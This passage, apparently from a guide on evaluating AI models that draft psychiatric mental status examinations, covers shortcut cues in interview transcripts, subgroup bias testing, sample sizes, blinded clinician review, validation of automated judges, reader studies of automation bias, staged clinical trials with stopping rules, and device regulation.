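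In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of neural network on these interviews. They trained one version of each on only the participant's words and another on only Ellie's. The table shows the models' F1 scores on 35 interviews.

| Network | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, which reads words in order | 0.72 | 0.84 |
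| Graph network, which ignores word order | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Both networks detected depression better when given only Ellie's side of the interview. The graph network relied mainly on a few questions about past mental health problems, such as "do you still go to therapy now". Ellie might ask anyone about a past diagnosis of depression, but a "yes" led to further questions, so the model could infer the participant's history from those questions. The Longformer's score stayed at 0.84 when Burdisso and colleagues gave it only the second half of Ellie's side, where most of these questions occur, but fell to 0.60 with only the first half.

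This shortcut would fail in a clinic where every patient is already in therapy and every interviewer asks about it. The question shows what a patient said about the past, but an MSE describes the patient's current state.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an Italian corpus, where the Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. These high scores come from data that the team also used to choose the best settings. The shortcut is real, but its advantage was much less consistent on new interviews in the separate DAIC-WOZ test set, where the graph network scored 0.62 with Ellie's words and 0.59 with the participant's, and the Longformer scored 0.53 with Ellie's words and 0.68 with the participant's.

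The Italian result may have another cause. Watawana and colleagues produced the interviewer's side by running speech recognition on the gaps between the participant's turns. They did the same for an English corpus, and one of its printed excerpts has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!", which looks like spurious text the software generated during a pause. If so, the "interviewer's words" also contain information about the participant's silences.

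An evaluator can adapt the test to a finished MSE model:

1. Delete the patient's words from each transcript and keep the interviewer's.
2. Ask clinicians which items the remaining text still settles, for example because the interviewer repeats what the patient said.
3. Run the model. All other items should become "not assessable".
4. If the model still gives definite ratings, compare them with the reference. Agreement beyond chance shows that the interviewer's words reveal the answer.
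5. Restore the patient's words and replace revealing follow-up questions with neutral ones, such as "Can you tell me more?" The ratings should stay the same if the patient's answers still make sense.

Watawana and colleagues suggest using only the participant's turns as a possible remedy. For an MSE model, this would remove necessary evidence, because a patient's "yes" can't be interpreted without the question.

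### Patients' age, sex and ethnicity

A model can work well on average in a new clinic and still fail one group of patients there. Leaving age and sex out of the input, as the RobIn team did, does not prevent this, because other features may differ between the groups. The evaluator has to record patients' age and sex and report results for each group.

One way to isolate the influence of a patient's age, gender or ethnicity is to change it in an otherwise identical case. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduces MENTAT, a set of 203 multiple-choice questions built for this purpose. Nine US clinicians wrote and annotated the questions without help from language models. The questions cover diagnosis, treatment, monitoring, triage (how urgently a patient needs care) and documentation. Each has five possible answers, and the evaluator can vary the patient's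 age, gender or ethnicity wherever it should not affect the decision.

Triage and documentation questions can have several defensible answers. Eight clinicians rated each option from 0 to 100, and a statistical model used their ratings to estimate how likely experts were to prefer one answer to another. Evaluators can therefore distinguish a second-best answer from a clearly wrong one.

The team tested 22 language models, most of them now old, and left one out of the averages because it did no better than guessing. Average accuracy was 77% for diagnosis, 74% for treatment, 65% for monitoring, 51% for triage and 44% for documentation, compared with 20% for guessing. The OpenAI and Anthropic models reached 91% for diagnosis but only 48% for triage, so a model's accuracy at diagnosis is a poor guide to its accuracy at triage.

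Accuracy also changed with the patient's details. The table shows some of the averages.

| Patient in the question | Diagnosis | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 85% | 71% |
| Male | 84% | 81% |
| Non-binary | 81% | 74% |
| "African American" | 89% | 70% |
| "Black" | 86% | 78% |
| "White" | 84% | 75% |
| "Hispanic" | 87% | 63% |
| Aged 18–33 | 90% | 71% |
| Aged 49–65 | 76% | 77% |

Lamparth and colleagues interpret these differences as statistically significant bias. The results show that irrelevant details can affect the models' answers, but the size and direction of the effect for each group are less certain. "Black" and "African American" describe largely the same people in the US, yet monitoring accuracy differed by eight points between the two labels. Some of the variation may therefore come from the wording rather than the group.

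The averages are also hard to compare. Diagnostic accuracy was 77% on the basic set but 84 to 89% for every ethnicity, although the underlying questions were the same. This may be partly because the averaging method gave more weight to models with narrower margins of error. A paired test, like the one for the altered interviews, would be clearer.

An evaluator can use MENTAT's method to test an MSE model by changing only the stated age or ethnicity in an interview transcript. MENTAT's own questions do not test MSE items. For example, its monitoring questions are about what to track after a patient starts treatment, according to the Stanford AI Lab. The question set also reflects US practice and covers only ages 18 to 65.

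Testing how a model handles real patients from a particular group requires interviews with members of that group. Changing a label is not enough, because these patients may also speak differently, describe symptoms in other words or trust the interviewer less.

### Dialect and culture

In several English dialects, "I don't hear no voices" means the speaker hears none. A model that cancels out the two negatives would rate hallucinations "present". To test for this, native speakers of the dialect can reword answers from existing interviews and record them, and clinicians who know the dialect can confirm that the meaning is the same. Comparing results from hand-corrected and automatic transcripts, as before, then shows whether an error comes from the transcription or the rating.

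Cultural differences are harder to test because the correct rating for delusions can depend on the patient's background. In some communities, mourners commonly say that a dead relative visits them, and a clinician from elsewhere may mistake this for psychosis. The invented cases below vary the belief and the information about the patient's community.

| Case | Expected rating for delusions |
|---|---|
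| A woman says her dead mother visits her at night and gives advice. Her family and congregation describe similar visits. | Absent |
| She says the same, but the interview contains nothing about her family or community. | Not assessable |
| She says her mother controls her through a transmitter in her tooth. Her family finds this strange and says it began last month. | Present |
| The first case again, with a different ethnicity stated. | Absent |

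Clinicians who know the community have to set these ratings, ideally after talking to its members. Even they may disagree about the second case.

The third case tests for the opposite mistake. A model that treats every unusual belief as normal in patients from a certain community will produce few false alarms there but miss people who are ill. The fourth case tests whether the model relies on the ethnic label instead of the family's account.

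Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Psychiatry in the age of AI*, note that patterns in data from phones and other devices differ between cultures and need calibration. In recordings, what counts as a long pause or a flat voice may also depend on the speaker's language and age, so an evaluator should check the measurements in people from each group who don't have the symptom.

### What a small group can show

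Suppose 200 patients in a test have delusions. Of these, 180 speak the clinic's main language as their first language, and the model detects delusions in 162 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. The other 20 speak it as a second language, and the model detects delusions in 12 of them, or 60%. Overall sensitivity is 174 out of 200, or 87%, which hides the model's poorer performance on second-language speakers because they are a small share of the patients.

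The 60% sensitivity is a rough estimate because it comes from 20 patients. Its 95% confidence interval is 39 to 78%, the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with finding 12 of 20. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests.

| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The model detects 60% of patients in the smaller group | Only as a best estimate |
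| It detects at least half of them | No, the true figure could be 39% |
| It detects fewer than 80% of them | Yes |
| It works less well for them than for the larger group | Yes, but the gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 52 percentage points |
| It meets a limit of 4% missed delusions in this group | No, even the top of the interval means that it misses 22% |

The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the 20 patients all came from one ward, or if the clinicians misunderstood them when making the reference ratings, the true sensitivity could lie outside the interval.

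Even if the model had detected delusions in all 20 patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so that result would not be enough to approve it for this group either. An evaluator should therefore describe the model's performance in such a group as unknown rather than say that the test found no problem.

To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% in one patient group to within 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 92 patients with delusions from that group. If the group makes up 10% of the clinic's patients and 30% of the group have delusions, this would mean assessing about 3,100 consecutive patients. Deliberately recruiting from the group, perhaps across several clinics, is much quicker. The evaluator should then keep the group's results separate, because an overall average would no longer reflect the clinic's usual mix of patients.

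## What clinicians must do in the evaluation, from test design to trial use

Besides supplying the reference ratings, clinicians must decide what the clinic will use the model for and which altered interviews are fair tests. They must also judge how much harm each error could do and whether to allow the model's use with patients.

| Stage | What clinicians decide | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
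| Intended use | Which patients and items the model covers, and what staff do with each rating | A senior psychiatrist, the staff who will use the model, and patients |
| Items and limits | Which errors are critical and how many the clinic can accept | Senior psychiatrists and patients |
| Perturbations | Whether an altered interview still has the same correct rating | Trained nurses, psychologists or trainees, with a senior psychiatrist for delusions and thought form |
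| Errors | How much harm each wrong rating could do | Clinicians who do not know whether a person or a model produced it |
| Reader study | How the output changes their own ratings | The staff who will use the model, including trainees |
| Decision to proceed | Whether to start, restrict or stop a trial | A group led by a senior psychiatrist without ties to the developer |

A statement of intended use can be short. A clinic might write: "The model reads transcripts of first outpatient interviews with German-speaking adults and drafts ratings for 40 AMDP items. The psychiatrist who conducted the interview checks every rating before it enters the file. Nobody uses the draft to decide whether a patient can go home." This statement determines much of the test plan. The evaluator needs outpatient interviews in German and has to test again if a ward later wants to use the model for inpatients.

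Senior psychiatrists have little time, so the clinic should save it for tasks where experience changes the answer, such as judging disputed delusions and setting the limits for critical errors. Nurses often see a patient for a whole shift and can tell whether a finding such as "no motor restlessness" fits what happened on the ward. Psychologists can check the cognitive items and analyse the agreement between raters. Trainees can note when the evidence for each item occurs in a recording.

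Patients can tell clinicians whether a draft misstates what they told the interviewer, and whether they would speak as openly with a recorder running. They may also weigh errors differently. A clinician may worry most about a missed delusion, while a patient who was once detained over a true story may worry more about a true statement being rated as a delusion. If a patient disputes a rating, a clinician should review the recording before counting the rating as an error, because patients who lack insight will also dispute correct ratings.

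### What two frameworks ask for

In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that combines psychological measurement with research on how clinics adopt new tools. The examples in the right-hand column apply its four criteria to the MSE.

| Criterion | Question | Example for an MSE model |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the tool do what it should? | Ratings of blunted affect match the panel's and do not simply follow the severity of depression |
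| Reliability | Does it do the same under different conditions? | Ratings stay the same with another microphone or in another clinic |
| Implementation | Can people use it effectively in practice? | Clinicians notice wrong ratings without losing the time that the draft saves |
| Maintenance | Does it stay effective and appropriate over time? | A year later, misses are still within the limit and trainees can still examine a patient unaided |

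Most robustness tests fall under reliability, so a model can pass them all and still fail the other three criteria.

The framework also distinguishes tools that assess people, tools that treat them and tools that summarise information. A model that rates transcripts is an assessment tool, and one that extracts findings from notes is a summarising tool. A system that drafts an MSE from a recording both assesses and summarises, so its evaluator should check whether the findings are accurate and whether the draft saves time or improves decisions.

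Arnaout and colleagues say a tool needs more evidence the closer it gets to patients. Exploratory work needs technical tests on existing data, validation needs experts and users, and deployment needs evidence on workflow, safety, fairness and long-term effects. They reviewed 135 papers on mental health from computational linguistics venues. Half relied only on technical metrics, and just over half included no human evaluation (the review gives 52% in a table and 54% in the text). Of 60 papers sampled at random, 68% were exploratory, 32% had reached validation and none had reached deployment. Evaluations published in clinical journals may be better. The framework for these stages is conceptual and doesn't include pass marks or detailed metrics.

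The first principle of VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health, is that experienced clinicians take part at every stage of design and validation (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). Clinicians wrote the scoring guide and the profiles of simulated users, rated how realistic those users seemed, and scored conversations to check the automated scoring.

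VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, so its results don't measure the accuracy of an MSE model. Its division of work is still useful. Evaluators who use simulated patients should have clinicians check the simulations before trusting any result. In the validation study by Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians' ratings of how openly a simulated user disclosed risk matched the instructions in only 37% of cases. A test designed to cover guarded patients could therefore include fewer of them than intended.

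### Blind and independent assessors

To judge the severity of errors fairly, clinicians should not know whether the model or a clinician made them. Suppose an evaluator has 30 wrong ratings from the model and 30 from clinicians. The evaluator puts all 60 into the same format and shuffles them, and two clinicians independently grade the worst plausible consequence of each. If each clinician spends three minutes per rating, the grading takes six hours of clinician time in total.

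In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists reviewed summaries of notes about a hypothetical patient with depression. The researchers randomly told them that either AI or another psychiatrist had written the summaries. The psychiatrists rated the summaries less favourably when they believed that AI had written them, whether or not the content was correct. Clinicians who know the source of an output could therefore grade a model's errors more harshly than a colleague's.

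Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) provide a good template for a blinded comparison in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They tested a language model that interviews patients, before and after extra training. In 120 text conversations, 32 psychiatrists played the patients, and a separate panel of 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them. The trained version scored higher in 46 of 60 matched pairs.

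The blinding was probably imperfect. The trained version took a median of 60 turns per interview and the original took eight, so the panel could easily tell the two apart, even without knowing which was which. After scoring, evaluators should ask assessors to guess which system produced each interview. If most guess correctly, the scores may partly reflect the assessors' expectations.

Some assessors must also be independent of the developer. All six clinicians who validated VERA-MH worked for Spring Health, and one had helped write the user profiles. Bentley and colleagues excluded that clinician from the analysis of realism, risk and disclosure. Nothing suggests that the others rated dishonestly, but people who share a company's training and assumptions may agree with one another more than outsiders would. For an MSE model, the panel for the final test, the clinicians who grade severity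 and the person who can stop the trial should have no financial tie to the vendor. If that is impossible, outside clinicians should re-rate a random sample.

### Can a language model replace the clinicians who check?

A panel that needs hours per interview cannot check thousands of outputs, so some evaluations use another language model as a judge. VERA-MH's first judge was a poor substitute for clinicians. It agreed with individual clinicians on 41 to 60% of ratings, depending on the topic, and tended to rate more leniently.

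After revising the scoring guide, Bentley and colleagues tested four language models as judges of 90 simulated conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters. Alpha was 0.77 among individual clinicians and 0.77 to 0.82 between each model and the clinicians' consensus. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later account of the benchmark, presents such figures as evidence that people can generally trust the automated scores in this setting.

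The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because a consensus removes some of the individual clinicians' errors. When Bentley and colleagues treated one judge, GPT-4o, as an additional rater, alpha was 0.76, about the same as between clinicians alone. That is still a good result, but overall agreement does not show the most important errors. The judges missed 15 to 23% of the responses that the clinicians' consensus rated as potentially very harmful. A clinic that chose the judge with the highest alpha against the consensus, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have chosen the one that missed the most of these responses, although the differences in alpha were small enough to be due to chance.

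*MentalHospital* makes a stronger case for automated judges. In this virtual environment by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), one language model plays a patient based on a real, de-identified record. The model under test interviews the patient, orders examinations, writes a note, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. Five specialised judges, together called MentalEval, then score empathy, interviewing, the note, diagnostic reasoning and treatment from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues built them in four steps:

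1. Twenty language models worked through 200 cases three times each, which produced 12,000 encounters.
2. Five large language models scored parts of these encounters against a written guide and explained their scores.
3. Where enough of the five agreed, their scores and explanations became training examples for small models based on Qwen3-8B. There were 45,236 such examples.
4. Where they disagreed, clinicians chose the assessment that fitted best. This produced 3,823 comparisons for a second round of training.

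The judges therefore learned mostly from other language models, and clinicians corrected them where those models disagreed. An error that all five models shared would have entered the training data without a clinician seeing it.

For the test, Yang and colleagues sampled 40 new cases and collected 200 outputs, 40 for each judge. Three experts rated each output.

| Measure | Before training | After step 3 | After step 4 |
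|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Same score as the experts | 36% | 64% | 79% |
| Average error in points | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so an error of one point counts a sixteenth as much as an error of four points. Kappa can therefore be 0.94 even though the judges gave a different score in one case out of five. For every judge, the average error equals the share of wrong scores, so each of the 42 wrong scores was off by exactly one point.

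These results show that clinicians' choices improved the judges, and that the judges made no large errors in this sample. But Yang and colleagues kept only outputs to which all three experts had given the same score, and did not report how many they discarded. The test therefore leaves out the cases on which experts disagree, where a clinic would most need help. The figures are also rough, because each judge was tested on 40 outputs. The empathy judge matched the experts on 29 of 40, or 72.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 84%.

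The 40 validation cases came from the centre that coordinated the original data collection, and language models had written all the outputs. Yet Yang and colleagues also used MentalEval to compare models with people. Human experts scored an average of 1.2 out of 5 for empathy, and a small medical model scored 2.2. The experts may have written curtly, or the judge may score wordy reassurance more highly. We cannot tell which from the validation, because it included no text by clinicians.

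The comparison with other judges also appears to cover only one of the five tasks and one small, untrained model. The article reports that a general-purpose language model matched the experts on only 22.5% of outputs, compared with 72.5% for MentalEval, but these are also the empathy judge's figures before and after training, respectively. Crowdworkers without specialist training reached 62.5%.

MentalHospital works with text only, and Yang and colleagues did not systematically test safety or bias. None of the five judges checks whether individual MSE findings are correct. A separate comparison with the patients' records comes closer to doing this. GPT-5.5's interviews brought out 85% of the recorded facts about the main complaint but only 56% of those about the mental state. Its notes included 55% of the facts about the main complaint and 66% of those about the mental state.

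An evaluator can use an automated judge to sort outputs, as long as clinicians check everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. The judge should come from a different model family than the system under test. Schmidgall and colleagues, for example, scored their Gemini-based interviewer with another Gemini model and then repeated the scoring with an OpenAI model. Final decisions on critical items should be based on clinicians' ratings.

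### A reader study, step by step

A clinician who checks a draft may correct its errors or adopt them. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of over-reliance, or automation bias. In errors of commission, clinicians follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In errors of omission, they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. A reader study measures both by comparing the same clinicians' ratings with and without the model's output.

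1. Choose 40 interviews with reference ratings, including ten in which the model's rating is wrong. Take these errors from the earlier tests, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Some should be omissions.
2. Recruit 20 clinicians with the same range of experience as the staff who will use the model.
3. Divide the clinicians into two groups and the interviews into two sets. The first group rates set A with the output and set B without it, and the second group does the reverse.
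4. After at least four weeks, when the clinicians have forgotten most details, swap the conditions. Shuffle the order of the interviews each time.
5. Show the output exactly as it will appear in the clinic, without revealing how many ratings are wrong.
6. Record each rating, the clinician's confidence, the time taken and whether the clinician replayed the recording.
7. Analyse right and wrong suggestions separately.

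The ten interviews with wrong suggestions give 200 pairs of ratings. Suppose the clinicians are right in 75% of the pairs without the model's output and in 60% with it.

| | With output: right | With output: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without output: right | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Without output: wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

In the table, accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. Of the 150 ratings that clinicians got right on their own, 40 (27%) became wrong after they saw the suggestion.

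Suppose that right suggestions raise accuracy from 75% to 85% and wrong ones lower it to 60%. Three-quarters of the suggestions in this study are right, so overall accuracy rises to about 79%. A report that gave only this average would make the output look helpful and leave out the harm from wrong suggestions. With these figures, the output raises average accuracy as long as fewer than 40% of suggestions are wrong (10 ÷ (10 + 15)). For suicidal thoughts, a clinic might still reject the output, because a new miss can do more harm than correcting several false alarms prevents.

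The study can also replace the guess, used in calculating error limits, about how many wrong suggestions clinicians fail to catch. Of the 200 wrong suggestions, 80 led to a wrong final rating, so clinicians failed to catch 40%. If all ten interviews had involved missed suicidal thoughts, the highest tolerable miss rate in the earlier example would be 0.5% ÷ 0.4 = 1.25%. This limit may be too high, since people who know they are in a study tend to check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

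The 200 pairs come from only 20 clinicians and ten interviews, so they are not independent. The analysis has to account for differences between clinicians and between interviews. Adding interviews usually helps more than adding ratings of the same interviews.

### What experiments on over-reliance have found

The closest experiment on over-reliance comes from autism assessment. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 paediatric clinicians and trainees four real cases each, two with a program called ADIS and two without. ADIS marks sentences that match diagnostic criteria and suggests whether the child has autism. For each case, the participants decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation.

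| | No support | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed medical training | 15 of 22 correct | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |
| Still in training | 13 of 20 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| All | 28 of 42 (67%) | 20 of 32 (63%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that ADIS can help inexperienced clinicians but that these clinicians rely on it too much. The evidence that it helps is weak, because trainees were right in 69% of cases when ADIS gave a correct suggestion and in 65% without any support. The evidence for over-reliance is suggestive at best, because it comes from only four decisions. Trainees got none of them right, but their true accuracy could still be as high as 53%.

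The two cases with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. In one of them, "River", participants were right in two of six decisions with the wrong suggestion and in three of six without it. River's notes contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. Some participants in both groups apparently overlooked this sentence or gave it little weight.

More important for supervision, participants were about as confident after wrong suggestions (1.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2) as after right ones (1.3). A clinic therefore cannot rely on clinicians to feel unsure and ask for a second opinion when a suggestion is wrong.

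The experiment with 83 psychiatrists included correct and incorrect summaries and treatment advice, but the published abstract reports how the psychiatrists rated the tools, not how often they adopted an error. Disliking AI does not protect clinicians from over-relying on it, because they can distrust a summary and still miss what it leaves out.

Stronger evidence comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

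We cannot predict from these figures how psychiatrists would behave. A radiologist and the software look at the same image, while a psychiatrist has met the patient and may remember a glance or a silence that the software never received. But a radiologist can look at a mammogram again, while a busy psychiatrist's memory of the patient fades before they read the draft. Only a reader study with MSE items can show which effect is larger.

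### The silent trial

If the model passes the reader study, the clinic can run it on live cases while hiding the output from the staff treating the patients. This silent trial exposes problems that prepared recordings do not, such as interrupted interviews, relatives who answer for the patient, and staff who forget to switch on the microphone. Patients must still give informed consent to the recording.

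Clinicians who take no part in the treatment rate a sample of the interviews without seeing the model's output. The sample should include all "present" ratings for critical items and a random selection of "absent" and "not assessable" ones. A small selection is not enough because it can miss the model's errors. In the earlier example, the first clinic's model rated 865 patients "absent" for suicidal thoughts, ten of whom had them. Clinicians who checked 100 of the 865 at random would have a 29% chance of finding none of the ten.

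The clinic also needs a rule for handling alarms before the trial starts. If the hidden output indicates suicidal thoughts that the treating doctor did not record, the evaluators cannot ethically leave it in a database for three months. A clinician outside the treating team should review such alarms the same day and contact the doctor if the recording supports them. The software stores its rating before the review, so the intervention does not distort the measurement of accuracy. The evaluators should analyse outcomes for these patients separately, because the intervention affects what happens to them.

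A silent trial in one clinic is usually too small to confirm a strict limit. With 200 first interviews a month and a prevalence of 5%, a clinic would need 30 months to find the 300 patients with suicidal thoughts required for a limit of 1%. Several clinics can pool their patients, as long as each also reports its own results. Otherwise, the clinic must not use the model for decisions that depend on that limit.

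### The supervised trial and rules for handing over

The treating clinicians first see the model's output in a supervised trial. They should start with a few experienced users and low-severity items, and continue to examine every patient themselves. For critical items, the clinician enters a rating before seeing the model's. This takes up some of the time the model was meant to save, but it shows how often the clinician would have missed a finding and how often the output changed a correct rating.

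The trial should measure how many wrong findings remain in the signed notes, since these are the ones that can harm patients. Time saved, the number of edits and patients' complaints are also useful measures. Few edits can mean that the drafts are good or that clinicians sign them without reading them. To find out which, a second clinician can compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings.

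*Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* recommends presenting outputs as drafts, requiring clinicians to confirm or edit important content, and building in clear routes for urgent cases. This perspective article uses *Psypilot*, a product for psychologists, as its case study but does not test whether these measures work. Clinicians may click "confirm" out of habit, so a clinic should check the signed notes even if its software requires confirmation.

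Rules for handing a case to a clinician should name the trigger, the person and the deadline. A clinic could start with these:

| Trigger | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts "present" | Alerts the treating clinician at once | Speaks to the patient before the patient leaves |
| Suicidal thoughts "not assessable" | Leaves the field open and blocks the signature | Asks the patient directly |
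| Passages missing from the recording or transcript | Withholds the affected ratings | Completes these items from the interview |
| A language or patient group outside the tests | Gives no ratings | Does the whole examination |
| Repeated runs give different ratings | Shows no rating for that item | Rates the item unaided |

A rating of "absent" for suicidal thoughts triggers nothing in this table, so clinicians still have to ask every patient about suicide.

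Software can also flag unusual inputs. Chandler, Foltz and colleagues (2021), in *Safeguarding against spurious AI-based predictions*, did this with a phone application in which people listened to a story and retold it. A model scored their memory from 1 to 6, and its scores correlated at 0.91 with those of trained raters. A separate algorithm flagged 18 of 846 retellings as unusual. The model's average error on these 18 was 1.3 points. Half of them were unusable, for example because the person said only that they could not remember.

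The method found cases that a person should review, but it used human scores that a clinic would not have. Chandler and colleagues suggest running it without the scores in practice. Such a filter would also miss errors in input that looks ordinary, like a misread "not" in a fluent interview.

### Monitoring and stopping

Patients, staff and software continue to change after the trial, so clinicians must keep checking a sample of the model's ratings. Before launch, they should agree on the error levels at which they will pause its use. Suppose a clinic accepts a model that misses delusions in 4% of the patients who have them, and reviews its ratings in batches of 50 such patients. At that rate, the model would miss two per batch on average, with a 5% chance of missing five or more. If the miss rate rises to 12%, a clinic that pauses at five misses has a 73% chance of detecting the problem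 within one batch.

Over 12 batches, a model that stays exactly at the limit would have a 45% chance of triggering at least one pause. That chance is acceptable if a pause means a few days of review, during which clinicians write their own notes, but it is too high for a rule that cancels the contract.

The clinic should stop the model without any calculation after certain events, such as an unannounced software change, a fault that assigns findings to the wrong patient, or serious harm to a patient after a wrong rating. Any clinician should be able to switch the model off for a patient, and one named person without a stake in the product should be able to switch it off for everyone. Staff have to practise examining patients without the model, or the clinic will hesitate to stop it.

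Patients also need a way to report errors. If a patient finds "hears voices" in their file but never said so, a clinician should compare the entry with the recording, correct it in every copied note and add the case to the monitoring data. Clinics that delete recordings after a few days can't make this comparison later, so they have to weigh privacy against the time patients need to read their notes.

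### Reporting standards and device rules

Three guidelines list what researchers should report. TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM extend an older standard for studies of prediction models, and DECIDE-AI covers the first use of decision support with real patients.

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Points that matter most for an MSE model |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of prediction models | Who made the reference ratings and whether they were blind, how the model handles missing or poor input, results for subgroups, patients' involvement |
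| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Language models in health care | Exact model version, prompts and settings, who assessed the outputs and how well they agreed |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early trials in live care | Who used the system and with what training, how often they followed or overrode it, errors and harm to patients |

An evaluator should go through the relevant checklist before collecting data, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards which model version rated an interview or whether a rater had seen the draft. The guidelines contain no pass marks, so a study can meet every item and still describe a dangerous model.

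Device law applies to software that the manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. This can include an MSE model but usually not a plain transcription program. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform repeatably and reliably. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI-based devices. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness against errors, and Article 14 requires that people can override the system and stay alert to over-reliance. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review (July 2026), postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Great Britain applies its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require safety and performance but have no separate provisions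 on AI robustness or human oversight. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers there have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use. In the US, manufacturers must validate device software for its intended use under quality rules that the Food and Drug Administration revised from 2 February 2026. No general US device rule requires human oversight of AI. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but a model that analyses signals from a patient's voice or face may not qualify.
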